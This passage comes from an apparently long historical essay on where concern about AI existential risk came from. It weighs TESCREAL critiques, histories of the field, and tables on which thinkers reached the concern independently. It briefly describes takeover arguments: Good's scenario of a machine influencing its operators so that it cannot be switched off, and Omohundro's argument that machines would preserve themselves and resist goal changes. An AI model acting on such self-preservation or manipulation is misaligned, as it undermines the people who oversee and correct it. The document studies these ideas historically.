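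Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone near it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for AI risk and still reject transhumanism. Torres discusses the split between "doomers" and "accelerationists" at length, but the label still obscures how many members had little interest in any of these futures. In the 2014 survey of effective altruists, nearly half of respondents did not report supporting work on AI risk, other existential risks or the far future.

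The bundle is also a poor guide to who believed in AI risk, because it groups people mainly by the future they hope for. It includes both Max More and Yudkowsky, although More never accepted the argument that worries Yudkowsky.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same method to trace Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to theological and ideological writing of the early and mid-twentieth century, but neither side's intellectual ancestry shows who is right about AI.

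### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres sort work on existential risk by its definitions, values, classifications and methods. They treat novelists and worried scientists as the field's prehistory. Lord Byron, for example, reportedly imagined people using steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that soot from the fires of a nuclear war could block sunlight and possibly cause human extinction.

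| Wave | Period | Values | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | From 2002 | Utilitarianism and transhumanism | List the possible causes of disaster and look for a way to prevent each one |
| Effective-altruist | After 2009 | Doing the most good, including for future people | Compare problems by how neglected, solvable and important they are |
| Systems-based | From about 2014 | Several ethical views | Study how weaknesses in connected systems let disasters develop |

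Some published histories date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper because he treated the various threats as one subject and counted the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. That date is reasonable for the concept but too late for the conversation behind the paper, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been arguing about superintelligence since 1998, and Leslie's book on human extinction came out in 1996.

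Beard and Torres write that the waves are not "cohesive social groups or schools of thought". Many scholars moved between waves without noticing much change in their thinking, and no wave replaced the one before it. A historian therefore cannot use the waves to work out who knew whom.

Beard and Torres also date the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005, five years too late. This places it three years after Bostrom's 2002 paper and in the same year as the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute. A reader might conclude that Yudkowsky's organisation grew out of Bostrom's work, even though they themselves describe the paper's passage on superintelligence as "echoing ideas from Yudkowsky".

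### How Torres can support both accounts

The two accounts classify different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the bundle is "kind of a cohesive entity", while the three waves are not cohesive groups. The bundle includes investors and company founders who have never published research on existential risk, and the third wave includes earth scientists and disaster researchers with no obvious place in the bundle. Where the accounts overlap, the transhumanist and effective-altruist waves can be stages in the bundle's history.

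One disagreement remains, over how central transhumanism is. Torres calls it the "backbone" of the bundle, but Beard and Torres write that effective altruism has no prior commitment to it. Gebru similarly conceded in the Truthdig conversation that the "REAL" part of the acronym, from rationalism to longtermism, does not have to be transhumanist, though she said longtermists seemed to her very similar to transhumanists. She thought the wish to maximise some kind of utility ran through all seven ideologies. A bundle based on that wish would also include utilitarians who have never thought about AI.

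The two accounts also have different aims. Beard and Torres hope to show that apparently contradictory scholars offer complementary views of one problem, so they have reason to avoid sharp divisions. In *TESCREAL*, a reference entry written after the 2024 paper, Torres presents the bundle as a tool for criticising the root causes of the AGI race, and a single movement is a clearer target for criticism than several partly connected ones. Torres dates this movement to the early 1990s, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism.

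### One epistemic community

Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's. Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* introduces the issue with its editors' complaint that a small group of industrialists shapes what computer scientists can say about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had come to influence companies, universities and governments. They concluded that these overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They traced the origins of its main ideas and then examined four kinds of activity:

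- **Community-building:** web forums and career advice.
- **Forecasting:** predictions about the progress of AI.
- **Research:** papers on AI safety.
- **Prizes:** competitions that reward work on questions the community considers important.

They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums and chooses a career in AI to reduce its risks. By the end, the student works at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers from those forums. The example shows how somebody could get the belief from the network without having heard of the Extropians.

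Their account of a merger fits the evidence that effective altruism and the rationalist community began separately. It is less useful for finding those beginnings, because the community-building, forecasting and prizes they studied are mostly recent. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, including AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms. Because they looked where the community gathers, they were unlikely to meet anyone who had come to the same worry alone. Their method can show how community members persuade and recruit one another, but it can't measure what share of people worried about AI became worried through the community.

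Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* places the edge between universities and an "intellectual ecosystem" that researchers worried about existential risk built for themselves. The Singularity Institute fits the description of that ecosystem well. The Future of Humanity Institute falls on both sides, since it helped build the ecosystem while belonging to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

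### Muehlhauser's view from inside

Muehlhauser began his history of the worry about AI well before the network existed, with the writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined machines making humans the inferior race. He went on to Turing, Good and Minsky. His companion timeline of arguments up to 1993, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, makes the general point that such ideas do not appear all at once in a few people's minds.

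His account narrows when it reaches the 1990s. He thought Vinge had probably done more than anyone to start people discussing AI risk, especially on the Extropians list and SL4. He then gave biographies of only three people, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, and apologised for writing most about Yudkowsky, his colleague. He gave a single paragraph to a separate literature on machine ethics, whose authors communicated little with people worried about AI risk.

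In 1970, Good proposed that somebody set up an association to discuss superintelligent machines. Muehlhauser wrote that nobody did so until either 1991, if the Extropy Institute counts, or 2000, if the Singularity Institute was the first, and he didn't choose between them. If the Extropy Institute counts, the Singularity Institute, which employed Muehlhauser, was the second organisation of its kind.

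Muehlhauser's choice of mailing lists also reflects which records survive. He knew of earlier discussions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, but nobody had recorded them. An email archive makes its participants easy to find, and a historian who relies on it may conclude that the discussion began with them.

He had access to people and memories that outsiders lacked, but he still made mistakes. For example, he wrote that Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Yale when the Singularity Institute made him an adviser in 2004, but Bostrom had moved to Oxford in 2003.

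Muehlhauser's account of effective altruism changed as the movement grew. In his 2012 history, he listed the "optimal philanthropy" community, including Giving What We Can, among the audiences that people concerned about AI had reached. Once the movement had a name, he counted LessWrong among its origins, giving rationalists some of the credit for it.

### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) also defines the boundary by ideas, but uses a different test. It calls people "transformationalists" if they believe that AGI is coming and that society must treat it as urgent, whether they expect it to be good or bad. It starts their history with the Singularitarians, whom it describes as a self-conscious movement of the 1980s and 1990s. Because the test depends on belief in imminent AGI, it includes enthusiasts who saw no danger and excludes anyone who thought AI could one day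 kill everyone, but probably not for centuries.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, draws the line around the same bundle as Gebru and Torres. They were mainly explaining why companies want to build AGI, whereas *Whose Safety?* treats the bundle as the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement. It adds that fear of an apocalypse drives the bundle's members to build AGI first rather than stopping them from developing it. A wider group makes it easier to attribute one member's conduct to another. The claim may describe some company founders, but it does not describe Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop.

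### Who gains from an early or late start

Tracing a long lineage helps critics connect present-day AI companies with eugenics, but it can also support insiders' arguments. *Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf and Florence, traces the AI safety movement to people on SL4 who hoped for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe. Rudolf and Florence regret the loss of those hopes because they think people in AI safety have become too preoccupied with avoiding extinction to imagine a good future. Torres considers the same kind of hope dangerous.

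Transhumanists also have a stake in this. Mindplex counts Yudkowsky among the "icons" of the Extropians list, though its writer rejects his conclusions about AI. Burden and colleagues, writing the history of an academic discipline, present its central problem as a refinement of older fears found in *Frankenstein*, Butler and Asimov, which gives the subject a more respectable origin than a mailing list would.

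If a writer has a stake in a date, that is a reason to check the date but not to reject it. The Extropians list existed, and the future rationalists were on it, regardless of who benefits from saying so. A historian can fairly ask people to apply the same rule for placing the edge even when it becomes inconvenient.

Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropians list is a good test of where a history places the edge. In it, he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Torres found the email, and Bostrom apologised in January 2023. He repudiated it, but Torres objected in Truthdig that he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned his words that month.

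The Centre could condemn the email without saying whether Bostrom had belonged to its movement. An effective altruist could accurately point out that he wrote it fifteen years before the movement had a name, but the same argument would exclude his 1998 remarks on superintelligence and his 2002 paper. Anyone who counts those as part of the network's early history because of the people he was talking to has to count the email as well.

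Critics have to be equally consistent. The email is evidence about Bostrom, and the replies could be evidence about the people who read it. It isn't evidence about Karnofsky or Hassenfeld, who founded GiveWell eleven years later for reasons unconnected with the list. To hold them responsible for it, a critic would have to link people through movements they had not yet encountered, and that rule would also give them credit for Bostrom's early arguments about AI.

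## Who counts as independent under each boundary?

To compare the four boundaries fairly, we need to apply them all to the same people. The fourteen people below include those most often suggested as having reached their concern about AI risk independently, four people close to the edge of the network, and three prominent AI researchers who spoke out later.

Nobody can test who would have taken AI risk seriously without the network, so the verdicts depend mainly on when people had contact with it. A person is "not independent" if, before the earliest clear sign that they took AI risk seriously, they had discussed the subject with someone inside the boundary or used that person's writing on it. A person is "independent" if nobody was inside the boundary yet, or if they had another known route to the concern and no known contact of either kind. The verdict is "undecided" if the surviving evidence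 doesn't show whether there was contact, or whether the contact or the concern came first.

People can take AI risk seriously without expecting or fearing a catastrophe. Hans Moravec thought machines would probably displace humanity and was fairly content with that. Robin Hanson has spent years arguing that Yudkowsky exaggerates the danger.

| Person and date of the evidence | Name | Institutional | Conversation | Idea |
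|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1959 to 1970 | Independent | Independent | Independent | Not independent |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Independent | Independent | Independent | Not independent |
| John Leslie, 1996 | Independent | Independent | Independent | Undecided |
| Kevin Warwick, 1997 | Independent | Independent | Independent | Undecided |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | Independent | Independent | Not independent | Not independent |
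| Martin Rees, 2003 | Independent | Independent | Undecided | Not independent |
| Richard Posner, 2004 | Independent | Independent | Undecided | Not independent |
| Nick Bostrom, 1997 to 1998 | Independent | Independent | Not independent | Not independent |
| Robin Hanson, 1994 | Independent | Independent | Undecided | Not independent |
| Shane Legg, 2008 | Independent | Undecided | Not independent | Not independent |
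| Steve Omohundro, 2007 to 2008 | Independent | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Stuart Russell, 2009 to 2014 | Independent | Undecided | Undecided | Not independent |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2015 to 2023 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | Not independent | Not independent | Not independent | Not independent |

### Good as a common source

Good had the idea decades before the network existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes him writing in 1959 that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". He wrote that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

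Good drew on colleagues and psychologists. During the Second World War he broke codes at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, and the two talked about intelligent machines. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, adds that Good had read Donald Hebb's 1949 book on how neurons learn, and that in 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. Barrat traces the idea of the intelligence explosion to talks Good gave in 1962, which is too late, given what Good wrote in 1959. But the IBM job may explain why Good, in his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

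Later writers passed Good's argument on. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion at length, complaining only that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge also used Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain, and answered Drexler's proposal to keep superhuman machines safely confined. An Extropian who read this essay therefore encountered the ideas of all three. Luke Muehlhauser read Good's paragraph before he had heard of transhumanism or the singularity, and it immediately changed his view of the future. His case resembles that of Marta the librarian, except that he later ran the Singularity Institute.

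Good's influence came mostly from that one paragraph. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he went further, proposing his association and explaining why people could not rely on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Yet apparently nobody cited the paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012, so anyone who made the off-switch argument in the 1990s had probably worked it out independently or heard it from somebody else.

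Good predates the network and influenced it, so he is better treated as a common source than as one more independent arrival. The totals below leave him out because counting him alongside people who were quoting him would count the same argument twice.

He was also slow to become a pessimist. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on" building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a short autobiography written in 1998 for a computing society's award, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant after Good's death. Vinge made a similar argument about competition in Hanson's debate, also in 1998. Good did not take part in that debate, and there is no evidence that it influenced him.

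### The other early cases

**Hans Moravec** wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". He wanted to build them anyway because he thought a larger and more capable culture would have a better chance of surviving asteroids, plagues and the death of the sun. Parts of the book began as essays in the mid-1970s, and Moravec acknowledged help from Vinge. The idea boundary includes Moravec because he and Vinge shared ideas, but the other three boundaries included no one when he wrote.

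Moravec's contact with the Extropians came later. He presented *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994) at the Extropy Institute's first conference. In April 1997 a subscriber forwarded *Moravec's Mind Age* (Easton, 1997), a magazine columnist's review of Moravec's next book, to the Extropians' mailing list. In May 2000, after Yudkowsky had cited one of Moravec's articles, Bradbury (2000) told the Extropians in *Moravec article available* that it contained "nothing much new for list oldies", so they had plainly been learning from Moravec for years.

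**John Leslie** came to the subject of extinction through Carter's doomsday argument, which he had been writing about since the late 1980s. *The End of the World* (1996) includes machines in a long list of threats. The Extropians list was still private or had only just opened when the book came out, and there is no sign that he took part. He could have got the idea of machines as a threat from Moravec's book, which had been in print for eight years, so it is unclear whether he counts as independent under the idea boundary.

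**Kevin Warwick**, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people within a couple of decades and threaten human existence. He drew on his work building robots that learned from experience, so his views have a known source outside the mailing lists. He may also have read Moravec or Vinge, who had already made similar predictions.

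**Bill Joy** explained in *Wired* in April 2000 how he came to worry about intelligent machines. He met Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book on the subject. Joy then read Moravec's latest book, which made him more uneasy. He is independent under the institutional boundary because his article came out three months before the Singularity Institute began. Under the conversation boundary, his only link to the network is that Moravec had spoken at the 1994 Extropian conference. That link is weak, especially since Kurzweil had alarmed Joy first.

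**Martin Rees**, the British Astronomer Royal, discussed AI among many dangers in *Our Final Century* (2003). He gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres place him in a tradition of worried scientists that goes back to the atomic bomb. But Burden and colleagues show that he knew the singularity literature, since he put Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. A person can get a question from someone whose answer they reject, so Rees is not independent under the idea boundary. Bostrom had published on extinction a year earlier, and both men were interested in the doomsday argument. It is unclear whether they had been in touch by then.

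**Richard Posner**, an American judge and legal scholar, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. The year before, he had reviewed Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, a novel about an engineered plague. His own book discusses Rees's book, and that link determines his entry in the idea column. Bostrom's "Existential Risks" had been available for more than two years, so Posner could easily have read the conversation's arguments, but it is uncertain whether they shaped his view of AI.

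### Cases close to the edge

**Nick Bostrom** is independent under the institutional boundary, because he wrote on superintelligence before the Singularity Institute existed, but not under the conversation boundary, because he had already joined the Extropians list. If the World Transhumanist Association counts as part of the network, he could also be "not independent" under the institutional boundary for 1998, though not for 1997.

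**Robin Hanson** had been thinking about AI for years before he joined the Extropians. When he moved to California in 1984, he met Drexler and the people around Project Xanadu, an early attempt to link the world's documents by computer. They talked about AI, nanotechnology and cryonics. Hanson later did AI research for Lockheed and NASA, and by 1994 he was publishing on the economics of minds copied into computers. He may have formed his view of the dangers before the list began in 1991 or during its first private years, so the conversation column is undecided.

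**Shane Legg**, a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has said that one of Kurzweil's books persuaded him around 2000 that human-level AI might arrive by about 2028. Around then he was working for Ben Goertzel, a regular participant in the Extropian and SL4 discussions, which makes Legg "not independent" under the conversation boundary. His forecast doesn't show that he was worried about AI, and the first firm evidence that he took the danger seriously is his 2008 doctoral thesis. By then people at the Singularity Institute had been writing about the danger for years. Legg may have become worried before or after he encountered their work, so his status under the institutional boundary is undecided.

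**Steve Omohundro**, an American computer scientist, made one of the most widely used arguments for AI risk. Starting from economists' theory of rational choice, he argued that a machine with almost any goal would try to keep itself running, gather resources, improve itself and resist changes to its goal, since all of these would help it succeed. His example was a chess program that could endanger people even though its only goal was to win. Bostrom later developed the argument under the name "instrumental convergence".

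Omohundro presented this work in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Singularity Institute, and published it in 2008. The invitation suggests he already had some contact with the institute. Resemblance to earlier ideas doesn't establish where he got his, either. Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* had a computer program that learned to preserve itself and acquire resources. Omohundro's economic reasoning was new, but it is hard to say how much of the rest he picked up from people who talked about the singularity.

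### Stuart Russell

**Stuart Russell** of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, was asking about the long-term effects of AI before the Singularity Institute existed. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) mentions a workshop called "The Big Picture" that he ran in the late 1990s. It left him with the impression that most people in the field had no interest in what major advances would lead to. He evidently did not need the network to start asking about AI's consequences, though that interest does not amount to a fear of extinction.

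His textbook's third edition, from December 2009, gave three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduces much of the passage. Russell and Norvig saw three sources of danger:

- A machine may misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system could detect an attack that isn't happening and start a war that kills billions.
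- Its makers may give it the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering could conclude that the best plan is to kill everyone, because people always find a way to suffer.
- Its learning may change it in ways nobody intended. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious danger, and introduced it with Good's paragraph.

The first two come from the ordinary theory of AI design, in which a system has to estimate what is happening and choose actions by some measure of success. An AI researcher could have worked them out without help. For the third, the textbook relied on Good, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Omohundro, and mentioned Moravec and Kurzweil. It credited the Riemann hypothesis example to Minsky, not Yudkowsky, so Russell or Norvig may have heard it from other AI researchers.

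Because of the textbook, Russell therefore doesn't count as independent under the idea boundary. His status under the institutional and conversation boundaries is undecided. By 2009 he had read at least one person inside both, Yudkowsky, who worked for the Singularity Institute, but nobody has shown whether Russell was already worried by then. Russell still counts as independent under the name boundary because Yudkowsky's chapter came out before LessWrong opened.

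Russell's contact with the network grew after that. In August 2013 he chaired a panel on the future of AI whose members included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. In his slides for the event, *The Future of AI*, he quoted Good's line about the last invention but left out the condition that the machine be docile. Instead he gave his own warning that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". By February 2014 he was advising Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees had helped to found. In his conversation with GiveWell he used Bostrom's paperclip argument and suggested that its staff talk to Bostrom. These ties formed too late to have influenced the textbook.

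### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

**Geoffrey Hinton**, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but said he changed his mind while trying to design computers that worked more like brains. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once by combining the strengths of their connections, while people pass on knowledge slowly through language. Hinton was also struck that Google's models could explain why a joke was funny. In 2025 he still gave the difference between digital and biological minds as his main reason for changing his mind.

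This explains why the danger became urgent for Hinton, but he seems to have accepted some version of it much earlier. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom describes him and Hinton talking at a meeting in London. Hinton said he saw little hope that advanced AI would be used for good, though he didn't expect it before about 2070. He also told the magazine's reporter that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton was already gloomy when he spoke to Bostrom, but Bostrom's book had been out for a year and we don't know where Hinton's gloom came from, so all four columns are undecided. His argument about copying is easier to place, since it came from his own research, much as Tomas's came from the factory.

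**Yoshua Bengio**, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has explained his change of mind similarly. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After trying ChatGPT in the winter of 2022 to 2023, he revised his estimate to between five and 20 years and began to worry about the world his children and grandson would live in. He gave much the same account in 2025, when he was launching a nonprofit to develop safer AI.

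Bengio had known the arguments for years before he became alarmed in 2023. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, whose leaders openly identified with effective altruism, gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for research on risks from advanced AI. In 2019 he joined a public exchange in which Russell and LeCun disagreed about whether machines would seek power. Because the grant had given him a formal tie to a labelled part of the network before he became alarmed, he is "not independent" in every column. By his own account, hearing the arguments had not been enough to alarm him. He might well have become worried in 2023 without the grant, but he would have had to find the arguments somewhere else.

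### The counts

The totals below cover the thirteen people other than Good. The table also gives the totals if the name or conversation boundary starts at a different date, or if the conversation boundary requires repeated contact.

| Rule | Independent | Undecided | Not independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Name, but starting in November 2006 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Institutional | 8 | 4 | 1 |
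| Conversation, from 1991 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Conversation, from 1984 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Conversation, from February 2000 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Conversation, from 1991, repeated contact only | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Idea | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Eight people count as independent under the name boundary but not under the idea boundary: Moravec, Joy, Rees, Posner, Bostrom, Hanson, Legg and Russell. Leslie, Warwick and Omohundro move only from independent to undecided. Hinton's and Bengio's classifications stay the same under every boundary, Hinton's because too little is known about his early views and Bengio's because his ties are recent and well documented.

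The number of independent people drops most between the institutional boundary and the conversation boundary, from eight to three. Of the five who no longer count as independent, only Joy and Bostrom become "not independent". Rees, Posner and Hanson become undecided. If every undecided case turned out to be independent, the number under the conversation boundary could be as high as nine.

The eleven people who count as independent of the network under the name boundary can still depend heavily on one another. Posner had read Rees, Joy had read Moravec, and Russell had read Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The discount for repeated sources therefore applies to them as much as to people inside the network.

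### Moving the date and requiring repeated contact

The choice of starting date matters most for Bostrom and Hanson. If the conversation begins with SL4 in February 2000, both count as independent because they had already published on the subject. So does Joy, who had read Kurzweil and Moravec by then. This raises the number of independent people from three to six. But that date is a poor one for studying influence because it excludes the 1998 debates, in which Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky were already answering one another.

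If we go back to 1984 and include the Xanadu circle, Hanson becomes "not independent" and Moravec becomes undecided, since he could have met some of its members before *Mind Children* came out. Only Leslie and Warwick are still independent. The results under the name boundary also depend on its start date. If it starts with Overcoming Bias in November 2006, when the rationalists had begun to gather but had no label, Legg, Omohundro and Russell become undecided, and the same eight people are independent as under the institutional boundary.

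Requiring repeated contact changes less. Moravec's only known appearance at an Extropian event was to present a paper in 1994, so he would no longer count as part of the conversation, and Joy would count as independent. The verdicts on Bostrom, Legg and Bengio would stay the same, because Bostrom spent years on the list, Legg worked for Goertzel, and Bengio's grant ran for four years. But the stricter rule can miss real influence, since Kurzweil alarmed Joy at a single conference.

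### Can anyone be independent under the idea boundary?

Nobody in the table is independent under the idea boundary, and one could object that nobody ever could be. If the boundary includes everyone who holds singularity ideas, then anyone who believes that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone is inside it by definition. The count of zero would then be true whatever the historical evidence showed.

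The rule counts people who "held or drew on" these ideas, and the objection is right about "held". The table uses only "drew on", which is a claim about where a belief came from, and evidence can show that claim to be false. Moravec fails to qualify as independent because he worked on his ideas with Vinge, and Russell because he quoted Good. Merely agreeing with Vinge or Good would not have excluded them.

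People can also conclude that machines are dangerous from other starting points. Samuel Butler did so in 1863 by treating machines as a new kind of species that was evolving faster than people. In 1974 the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued that a robot free to reason for itself would be perfectly safe only if its makers knew every present and future human purpose exactly. Versenyi was concerned with the safety of robots in general, not extinction, but the problem he described is close to the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about in 1998. The missile defence system in Russell and Norvig's example could be dangerous without being intelligent enough to improve itself. Someone who came to believe in AI risk by studying false alarms in nuclear warning systems could be independent under all four rules.

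Warwick is the early case most likely to count as independent under the idea boundary. He would qualify if a dated draft or lecture showed that he had reached his conclusion from his own robots before reading Moravec, Vinge or Good. A note in his copy of Moravec's *Mind Children* could just as easily show that he had not.
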